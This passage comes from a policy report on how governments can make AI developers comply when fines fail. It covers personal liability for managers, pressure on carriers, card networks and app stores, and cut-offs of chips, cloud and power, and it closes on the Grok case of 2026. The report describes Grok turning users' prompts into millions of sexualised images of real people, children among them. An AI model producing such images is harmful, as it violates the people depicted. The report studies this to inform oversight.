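Personal liability can sometimes reach a company's managers even when regulators cannot collect its fines, though. Clearview AI has not paid its European fines, but its managers may still want to visit Europe. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face prison if convicted. A year earlier, the Dutch data protection authority had said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Neither step is known to have led to a charge. Even so, the possibility of arrest burdens a manager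 with family, customers or conferences in Europe in a way that Clearview's unpaid fines did not.

Threatening local employees can backfire. X said it closed its Brazilian office because of such a threat. If a country jails local staff for decisions made at headquarters, companies may stop employing anyone there, which would leave the regulator with even less leverage.

### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors also tend to find evidence against the people who handled a problem, who may not have caused it. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, was responsible for its response when hackers stole the details of 57 million people in 2016. Prosecutors charged him but not the chief executive, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of hiding the theft from the government. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

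A safety officer at an AI developer who warned against a release and was overruled could be held personally liable, since the documents would prove that the officer knew about the danger. The British banking regime reduces this risk by tying liability to a written list of responsibilities, but a bank can still assign responsibility for a dangerous area to someone with little power. A law for AI could guard against that by requiring the person who makes the final decision on a release to sign for it, and by protecting anyone who objected in writing.

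Such a law might also make managers too careful. A manager risks prison for approving a harmful model but very little for delaying a useful one by a year, so he may delay whenever he is unsure. Some capable people would refuse the job. The duty to take reasonable steps limits this problem if the regulator explains in advance which steps are enough. This is difficult in AI because experts still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe. The Online Safety Act avoids much of the difficulty because a manager can be guilty of disobeying an instruction only after Ofcom has told the company exactly what to do.

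### Punishing a person for a company's act

Durov objected that a country unhappy with an internet service should take legal action "against the service itself", Fortune reported. Telegram called it "absurd" to hold a platform or its owner responsible for how people abuse it.

The objection is strong if an owner could not have known about the crimes or prevented them, but weaker if he was told of them repeatedly and had the power to act. An American child protection organisation told the French investigators that it had sent Telegram 400 reports in 2023 alone. Durov acknowledged the contacts, but said that Telegram had effective measures and that the authorities had often failed to report abuse correctly. French law requires an accomplice to have helped knowingly, so a court would have to decide what Durov knew and did, and his app's popularity among criminals would not be enough to convict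 him.

That protection depends on the courts that apply it. On 29 July 2026 Russia's security service, the FSB, charged Durov with facilitating terrorism and issued an international arrest warrant. It accused Telegram of failing to remove material that Ukrainian agents and terrorists had used to plan attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's FSB Charges Telegram Founder with Facilitating Terrorism* (2026). Durov called the case politically motivated, and Euronews' *Russia issues international arrest warrant for Telegram founder Durov* (2026) notes that the Kremlin often brings such charges against its political enemies. As written, the accusation resembles the French one, since both blame an owner for content he left on his platform.

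## Acting through app stores, payment firms and networks

A company whose owner stays abroad still needs other firms to reach its customers and collect their money. Regulators can therefore put pressure on those firms, an approach called supplier leverage. A phone company, bank or app store, like an internet provider ordered to block a site, cannot easily defy a local regulator, because it would risk its whole business in the country for the sake of one customer.

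The supplier also gains much less from the breach than the developer does. Suppose the developer in the earlier example made its $10 billion through sales that one payment firm handled for a 2% fee. The EU's maximum fine in that example, $1.5 billion, does not deter the developer. But the payment firm would earn only $200 million from those sales, so the same $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above about 13%.

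Schemes that act through suppliers, such as app stores, payment firms and networks, usually require them to withdraw service from any company on a list kept by a regulator or an industry body, and penalise suppliers that don't. The UK's court orders against payment firms work partly like this, as does the US law that threatened app stores with penalties for distributing TikTok. The longest record comes from American efforts to stop robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice.

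### Robocall fines that nobody paid

The FCC fined robocallers and other illegal telemarketers $208 million in the four years to 2019 but collected $6,790, according to figures the Wall Street Journal obtained through a records request (Techdirt, *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected*, 2019). An FCC spokesman told the newspaper that many of the offenders were individuals and small operations (Harton, 2019).

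The FCC cannot sue to collect its fines, so it has to refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine robocall cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Winning a case may not produce any money. In 2024 a company that had helped make billions of illegal calls accepted a $10 million penalty, but the order suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

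The Congressional Research Service also says the department recovered $9.9 million from a man in Idaho that year. But the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that neither agency collected any robocall penalties in 2024, so he may have lost in court but not paid.

### Carriers that must refuse the calls

The largest robocall operation the FCC had ever investigated made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021, offering fake car warranties. Two of its central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already under lifetime bans on telemarketing. In July 2022 the FCC warned eight carriers and then ordered all other US carriers to refuse the group's calls, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Orders Carriers to Stop Auto Warranty Scam Traffic*.

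The FCC (2023) announced that the calls had fallen by 99%. Techdirt's *FCC, State Action Nets An Amazing 80% Reduction In Auto Warranty Scam* (2022) reported that the call-blocking company YouMail had measured an 80% fall in car warranty scam calls. Ohio's attorney general sued members of the group at about the same time, so the order to carriers may not account for the whole drop. The fine of almost $300 million explains very little of it, because the FCC imposed it a year after the calls had dropped. The group never responded, and within two months the FCC had referred the debt to the Justice Department.

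The FCC can also cut off a carrier itself through the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it created in 2021. Every company that carries voice calls must file a certificate in the database explaining how it prevents illegal robocalls. If the FCC deletes the certificate, all other carriers must stop accepting calls directly from that company. *AI Model Registries* proposes a register that relies on the same idea, under which other firms could use only registered AI models.

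An industry group traces suspicious calls back through the network to find out which carriers let illegal calls in. Each carrier has 24 hours to name the carrier that handed it the call, and any that refuses risks removal from the database. The FCC can therefore act without finding the caller.

Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, Steve Kramer sent voters calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and by December had referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, settled in August, agreeing to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly. Unlike Kramer, Lingo had a reason to cooperate because it needed the FCC's continued permission to carry calls.

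### The mass removals of 2025

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their certificates or explain why they should stay in the database. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 of them that had also apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators (FCC, 2025). On 25 August it removed over 1,200 more, which it described as "effectively disconnecting them" from the US phone network (FCC, 2025). Other carriers had two business days to stop accepting their calls. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* puts the two removals at about 13.7% of all certificates, which implies that nearly 9,000 remained.

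The effect on the number of calls is hard to see. Americans received just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, 24% fewer than in April, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). But the decline had started months before the removals, and by July 2026 monthly calls were back above 4.3 billion (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The total for 2025 was only about 1% lower than for 2024, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

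These figures include lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen moderately without the totals showing it, but they show no lasting improvement. The order against the warranty calls required every carrier to refuse one group's traffic, whereas most of the companies removed in 2025 had failed to complete their paperwork and may have carried few illegal calls. A robocaller who lost one carrier could also move to any of the thousands that remained.

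The FCC has since tightened the system. In February 2026 it introduced fines for false or late filings (Knutsson, *FCC cracks down on robocall reporting violations*). On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). A bill in Congress would also require carriers to post a bond before doing business, which should make fines easier to collect.

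### The banks behind spam

Pressure on a company's suppliers works best when they provide a service that is hard to replace. To find the service whose loss would hurt spammers most, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected three months of spam, traced the websites it advertised and placed over 100 orders. Payment records showed that a few banks handled the money for 95% of the drugs, software and fake luxury goods that the spam advertised. A seller could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank took weeks, and the old one might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds.

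Soon afterwards, companies whose brands the sellers were copying began to exploit this weakness. A company would buy a sample and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. The bank usually closed the seller's account within 30 days.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the results in *Priceless* (2012). Over two years, they completed 429 purchases from 40 sales organisations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. Whenever a seller stopped using a payment account, the researchers recorded what happened to their next orders.

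| Next orders after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Drug sellers, after a complaint (32) | Software sellers, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than after losing an account for another reason. Software sellers did worse, though the 38% represents only six accounts. One large software company complained about all the organisations selling its products, and then about each new account they opened. Within weeks, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all these software programmes had closed.

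At least two of them survived by dropping that company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but one spammer said this left him with only about 10% of his orders. Others disguised their sales with false industry codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries. Almost 90% of drug payments carried the correct code in 2010, but about half carried a false one after Visa tightened its rules. Sellers also tried Bitcoin and other alternatives to cards, with little success.

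The study covered only Visa payments, and the brand owners did not choose their targets at random, so its percentages are rough. It still suggests that closing accounts works when someone keeps pursuing every seller. A regulator could try the same against small AI apps that take card payments for an illegal service.

The payments industry also keeps a list of excluded companies. GoDaddy explains that when a processor closes an account for fraud or breaking card rules, it adds the merchant to Mastercard's MATCH list, which other processors check before accepting a customer. Processors that ignore fraud can face penalties themselves. Truth in Advertising counts 46 federal lawsuits that the FTC has brought against payment processors since 2001.

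### Pornhub and the card networks

In early December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child rape and other abuse on Pornhub, where anyone could upload a video. On 8 December Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading. Two days later Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. On 14 December Pornhub suspended the videos that unverified users had uploaded, about 10 million and more than two thirds of its collection.

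Few regulators have obtained a change that large in ten days. Bad publicity had already prompted the ban on new uploads, so the card networks caused only part of the change. But Pornhub removed the existing videos only after losing the networks' services, even though most visitors watched for free and much of its income came from advertisers.

The suspension was indiscriminate. Many of the videos were lawful, and performers who had verified their identities lost card payments for the clips they sold. Neither network restored payments to Pornhub in return for the removals, so other sites had little reason to expect that cooperating would restore theirs.

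### Removing an app from phones

In most countries iPhone users can normally install apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple has had to allow other stores in the EU since 2024, but it still checks the apps they offer. If Apple rejects an app altogether, ordinary iPhone users have no easy way to install it.

Android is more open because people can still get an app from another store or a website after Google removes it from its Play store. Google can also use Android's built-in scanner to warn users about a harmful app or disable it. In 2025 it announced plans to block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, which would make it harder for anonymous developers to distribute apps directly.

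Removal from a store usually leaves existing copies in place. Undressing apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked, kept working on test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). Users can also still reach a developer's website through the phone's browser, and business customers who connect their own software to a model do not need the app. Removal therefore most hurts apps that people find by browsing the store. A famous chatbot would lose fewer users because they already know its web address.

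### Apps that undress people

Apple and Google forbid undressing apps, yet investigators kept finding them in 2026. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, found 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple removed 28 and Google removed more than two dozen. After a second investigation in April, Apple removed 15 more and Google seven, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*.

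In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps that use AI to undress people in photos, and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Apple then took down several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). But in October the Tech Transparency Project found that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could still access 135 undressing apps. It counted 5.5 billion downloads of these apps, though that total probably includes general image editors that most people use for other purposes.

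Some developers hide what their apps do. In November WIRED reported on more than 400 linked apps and web addresses, many of which posed as everyday tools such as workout coaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), each app contacted a server after installation, and the server's response controlled whether the innocent or the sexual version appeared. People who had clicked on certain advertisements apparently got the sexual version, so a store's reviewers could easily miss it. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reported that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Fining such a company might be no more effective than fining a robocaller, because the fine could be just as hard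 to collect.

The stores removed apps mainly after outsiders had found them. The stores take up to 30% of what users spend in apps, according to Android Authority. The apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in January had earned around $117 million, as People of Color in Tech (2026) reported, so the stores' share was at most about $35 million, a tiny sum that either company could easily give up. But they also had little to lose by searching slowly, whereas a phone carrier that ignores illegal calls can lose its place in the FCC's database. Apple was more cautious with Grok, a prominent app that it threatened to remove but did not, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026).

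### Decisions without a hearing

Private firms can usually end a customer's contract without hearing the customer's side, and they may treat similar customers differently. Vice reported that PayPal stopped serving HelloSpy, which sold software for secretly monitoring phones, but continued to process payments for other companies that sold such software. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, approved of PayPal's decision to drop HelloSpy but said she was "generally wary" of calls for financial platforms to censor.

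Officials can also use private firms to avoid the courts. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classifieds site that carried advertisements for sex. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court ruled that Dart had probably violated the site's right to free speech by threatening the card companies, and ordered him to stop.

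A formal order from a regulator or court avoids much of this problem, because the company can see the evidence and appeal. It takes longer, though. The FCC removed the 1,200 carriers almost 17 months after it first told most of them that their certificates were faulty. For urgent cases, a law could let a regulator suspend a service at once and require a court to review the decision within days.

### Cutting off lawful customers

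A supplier earns so little from each customer that it has a reason to drop lawful customers that look risky. A payment firm that charges a 2% fee earns $20,000 from a shop with $1 million in sales. If the firm thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the shop will cost it a $1 million fine, it is better off closing the account, even though the shop is very probably lawful. In July 2025 the games site Itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns about some of them.

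A law could reduce this risk by penalising suppliers only for serving companies on an official list, as the robocall rules mostly do. Suppliers would then not have to guess who might be breaking the law. But the list would miss disguised apps until somebody discovered them, so app stores would probably still need some duty to search for them.

### Developers with few suppliers to press

Pressure through suppliers is weaker against a developer that owns the services it depends on. Google makes AI models and also controls Android, the Play store, a payment service and its own data centres. Apple could remove Google's AI app from iPhones, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its assistant Siri on Google's models, so cutting ties with Google more broadly would hurt Apple too. In Brazil, Starlink at first refused to block X, which had the same controlling owner.

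Developers that sell mainly to businesses are also hard to reach this way, because their customers can pay by bank transfer and connect directly to the developers' servers. If 40% of the $10 billion gain came from such customers, app stores and card networks together could remove at most 60% of it, less than the 85% needed for a guaranteed $1.5 billion fine to deter the developer. To remove more, a government would have to act through banks, the business customers themselves, or the cloud providers that run the models.

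## Cutting off chips, cloud computing and power

A developer needs chips to run a model, even if it can sell one without an app store. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and serving millions of users takes many more. Losing this compute would stop even an owner who did not care about fines, as would a block or the loss of a licence.

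### Why compute is hard to replace

The other main inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take away. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips are much easier to control because they are physical objects. A supplier can refuse to deliver them, and a regulator can count them and estimate how large a model they could train. A big cluster is also hard to hide, because it fills a data centre and uses a lot of electricity.

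Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A developer that Nvidia refused to supply could turn to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD, but TSMC makes most of those too. This makes a chip supplier harder to replace than a spammer's bank, which the spammer can replace within weeks.

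Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The high cost of training frontier models helps the regulator, since few customers can afford it.

### Checking who rents the chips

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, a practice called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require the same of cloud companies. A company would verify any customer that used more than a set amount of compute, keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched an official description of high risk. The government could then order the company to refuse some of them.

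The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which cloud companies can work out from their bills because they charge by the chip-hour. The figure in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is 10^26 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that capacity, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. Reaching the threshold would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for just over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would owe almost $140 million, a bill the cloud company would be very unlikely to miss.

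A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among four cloud companies, so that each saw only 17 million chip-hours. The companies would have to compare records to catch this. Egan and Heim recommended that the government explain how the companies could do so without breaking competition law.

Part of the aim was to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a total ban on renting because it would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They also pointed out that renting leaves the American side with more control, because a cloud company can shut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has sold.

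The Biden administration took up part of the idea in October 2023, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

Customer checks only show a regulator whom to act against. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies could act themselves. A company could withhold chips for a large training run until the customer proved it had the required approval. It could also slow a customer's computing, switch off one suspicious task, or close the account. These steps would give a regulator something like the enforcement pyramid, with account closure much more severe than the rest.

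Closing an account is technically easy, and cloud companies already do it to customers who break their terms. They can probably also tell a large training run from a model answering users' questions, because the two use chips differently. But they cannot tell which model a customer is running, or whether it has passed a safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data. A regulator could therefore order a cloud company to refuse a developer any more large training runs, but would struggle to make the company stop one dangerous model while leaving the developer's others running.

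Since 2024, training has also become harder for cloud companies to distinguish from ordinary use, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt tasks many times and rewarding its successes.

Cloud companies would also be more reluctant than payment firms to cut off a developer, because they have more to lose. If the developer pays a cloud company $20 billion a year, of which 30% is profit, closing the account would cost the cloud company $6 billion a year, compared with $200 million for the payment firm in the earlier example. The cloud company might therefore prefer to pay a $1.5 billion fine. Some cloud companies also own part of the developers they serve, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

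A larger threat would be to cut off the cloud company's own supply of chips. Heim and colleagues mention that a law could make security duties a condition of a licence to buy AI chips. A duty to refuse certain customers could be a condition too.

### The ban that stopped ZTE

No government has withheld chips from an AI developer as a penalty for breaking a safety rule. The closest precedent is the case of ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. For years ZTE shipped products containing American components to Iran, in breach of US sanctions. It also sent goods to North Korea and lied to investigators.

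In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods, but could activate it if ZTE broke the agreement.

ZTE had told the department that it was punishing 39 employees for the scheme. In early 2018 it admitted that it had dismissed four senior employees but had not disciplined the other 35 or cut their bonuses. On 16 April the department announced that it was activating the ban, which barred ZTE from buying the American chips that went into its phones and network equipment. On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

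Four days later, President Trump wrote that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership within 30 days and, for ten years, pay for a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

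ZTE had paid $892 million under the first settlement but had not cut the bonuses of most of those responsible. The ban forced it to replace its entire leadership in less than three months. But the ban hurt American suppliers. Acacia Communications, which had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost about a third of its market value in a day. The ban also led China's leaders to spend more on making their own chips, which weakens any later ban.

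A similar ban would take longer to hurt an AI developer that owned its chips. ZTE needed new components for every phone it made, so it stopped production when its stock ran out. An AI developer can use the same chips for years. A ban would work faster if it also covered repairs and software updates, or if the developer rented its chips from a cloud company that had to obey the ban.

Governments could also make access to chips conditional on good conduct from the start. Egan and Heim cite Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, who wanted the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers that accepted minimum standards. Sastry and colleagues discuss building controls into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how many other chips each one can connect to, which would prevent anyone from assembling a very large cluster, or an authority could disable chips remotely. Another design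 would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether any of these controls was desirable, and some of the technology would need years of research.

### What American law allows now

The strongest American powers over compute are export controls, and those Congress is considering mostly concern China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would treat renting controlled chips to a foreign customer as an export that needs the same licence as shipping them, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). The Commerce Department has already warned that existing rules may require a licence when a cloud company has reason to know that the AI training it hosts will benefit users in certain countries, including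 China.

The gap was still open in late June, when two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This is much weaker than requiring companies to check their customers, though it might reassure a company that feared being sued for sharing a customer's details.

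Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would help the government find chips after export. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March. It would require inspections or inventories of exported chips, regular declarations from licence holders and a way to check a chip's location by sending it a signal. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip never replies, the government learns that it may be missing but not where it is.

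None of these bills appears to have become law. In August Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four more on export controls and Chinese AI, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). But the Commerce Department has relaxed its rule on exporting Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Since January it has considered these exports case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Buyers must meet security conditions and identify who will use the chips.

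Export controls have also had to rely on fines. David Peters, the official in charge of enforcing the controls, told Congress that companies too often treat the penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". The maximum civil penalty per violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chip-making equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea. Alvarez & Marsal ranked this as the second-largest penalty of its kind.

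These laws would do little against an American developer that broke an AI safety rule at home. An export ban can stop a company from shipping goods abroad, but not from buying chips in the United States. Congress would need to pass a separate law to block those purchases. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, since it would let a government body limit what goes into developing a model.

### Power for a developer that owns its data centres

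Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, so no outside cloud company can shut them off. Heim and colleagues would give such companies the same duties as cloud providers, but a developer that ignores a regulator is unlikely to enforce the rules against itself. It still needs electricity, though. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and a developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid the wait usually needs an air pollution permit.

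Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed dozens of gas turbines without these permits at its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the county later granted permits for 15. It then built a second data centre nearby and powered it from Southaven, just across the state border in Mississippi. It had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By October it had 69.

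Mississippi's environmental agency had told xAI it needed no permits, because the turbines stood on trailers and would run for less than a year. The civil rights organisation NAACP disagreed and sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, each "mobile" turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long. The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the plant could emit over 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make it the largest industrial source in the Memphis area (Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits.

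xAI replied that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. A Pentagon official told the court that the military had used xAI's model Grok in attacks on Iran and that hindering the company would harm national security. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that shutting down the turbines would disrupt the state's economy, in which xAI was investing $20 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for enforcing the Clean Air Act, added its support for dismissal a month later, according to SEJ's *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*.

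So far the NAACP has won the main rulings. On 20 October Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but denied its request to dismiss it. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes her finding that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue when governments "decline to enforce" the law. Three days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

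Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and she is not known to have ruled on the request to stop the turbines. The government has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit, and xAI supported that request.

A shutdown would cost xAI far more than a fine. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026)), or about $45 million a year for a single continuing violation. If a data centre cost $20 billion and loses a quarter of its value each year as its chips age, each month without power would waste over $400 million, about 110 times the penalty for that month.

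But a shutdown may come too late to matter. Mississippi approved permits for a permanent plant on the site in March 2026, and xAI expected to finish it early in 2027. When that plant fell behind schedule, the state let some of the temporary turbines run for another five months. xAI would have found it harder to wait out a refusal that came before it had installed anything.

Air permits are also a poor way to enforce AI rules, because the law lets an agency consider pollution but not a model's safety. If an agency refused a permit for a clean power plant to punish a developer for skipping a safety test, a court would probably overturn the decision. A government that wanted this authority would have to write it into its AI law, for instance by letting a court disconnect a data centre whose owner had ignored an order to stop training.

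### Ways round a cut-off

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past export controls. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with directing a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that sum would buy about 62,500 chips. Together, they could complete the 10^26-operation training run in under seven weeks. But smuggled chips probably go to many buyers over a long period. An American developer would also find it harder to hide a data centre full of them than a company would in a country that welcomed the trade.

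A developer could also rent chips from a cloud company abroad. If that company depended on American chips, the United States could threaten to block further sales, but the company would keep the chips it had. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, since developers might otherwise move to wherever oversight was weakest.

Falling training costs create a slower problem. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years. The bill would fall from almost $140 million to little more than $4 million, which far more customers could afford. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly for this reason, though a lower threshold would burden smaller companies, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

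If training takes less computing power, a cut-off can still set back a leading developer. Its rivals benefit from the same improvement, so a company with a tenth of their chips would fall behind them. But the cut-off would only delay the company, which would reach the same dangerous ability later.

### The current model and the next one

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A large model can run on a few servers, so a developer that lost 99% of its 100,000 chips could still run dozens of copies. But the developer could no longer serve hundreds of millions of users or train a competitive successor.

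| Measure | Effect on the current model | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell new chips | Little at first | Slower training, and a growing disadvantage against rivals |
| Refusing large training runs in the cloud | None | Stops it unless the developer has chips elsewhere |
| Closing all cloud accounts | Ends the service unless the developer has chips elsewhere | Stops it unless the developer has chips elsewhere |
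| Cutting power to the developer's own data centre | Less capacity, or none if it has no other site | Delay until power returns or the developer finds another site |

Suppose half of the developer's $10 billion gain came from its current model and half from its next one. Cutting off new chips could remove at most the half from the next model. If the developer were certain to be fined $1.5 billion, deterring it would require removing 85% of the gain, so cutting off chips would fall well short. It could be just enough if the certain fine were $5 billion. If the developer rented all its computing power, closing its cloud accounts could remove almost all of the gain, but its lawful customers would also lose the service.

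The strongest argument for controlling compute is that it can deter an owner who wants above all to build the most powerful model in the world. He cares about little besides the next model, so denying him the compute to train it would hurt him more than any fine, and existing users could keep their service.

The same measure would not stop a current model that was already helping people to build weapons. A regulator would have to shut down every data centre running the model before anyone copied its files elsewhere. That would not work for an open-weight model, because its files are already public.

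## Which measures changed Grok in 2026

Most of the companies in the cases so far faced one or two measures, and few of them made AI. In January 2026, governments, regulators and Apple put many kinds of pressure on one AI developer, Musk's xAI, which made Grok and owned X. Users had made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok and flooded X with them.

On X, anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and the new picture appeared in the same conversation. Grok also has its own app and website, where nobody else sees the exchange unless the user shares it. Most of the early changes applied only to Grok on X.

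### Millions of pictures in nine days

On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Grok had posted 311,762 images on X in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

Estimates of how many images were sexual differ, partly because researchers counted different things. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", about four fifths of them women. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least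 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH included men and children, and counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised. It estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children, based on only 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

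These totals include some pictures that people wanted of themselves. The newsletter Indicator noted that adult content creators seemed to account for a sizeable part of the activity it could see.

The episode also brought attention to X. On 6 January, its head of product said a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

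### The steps and the changes

The table lists the main steps taken against X and xAI and the changes the companies made. Its dates come from regulators' announcements, news reports and the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step against X or xAI | Change by the companies, and where |
|---|---|---|
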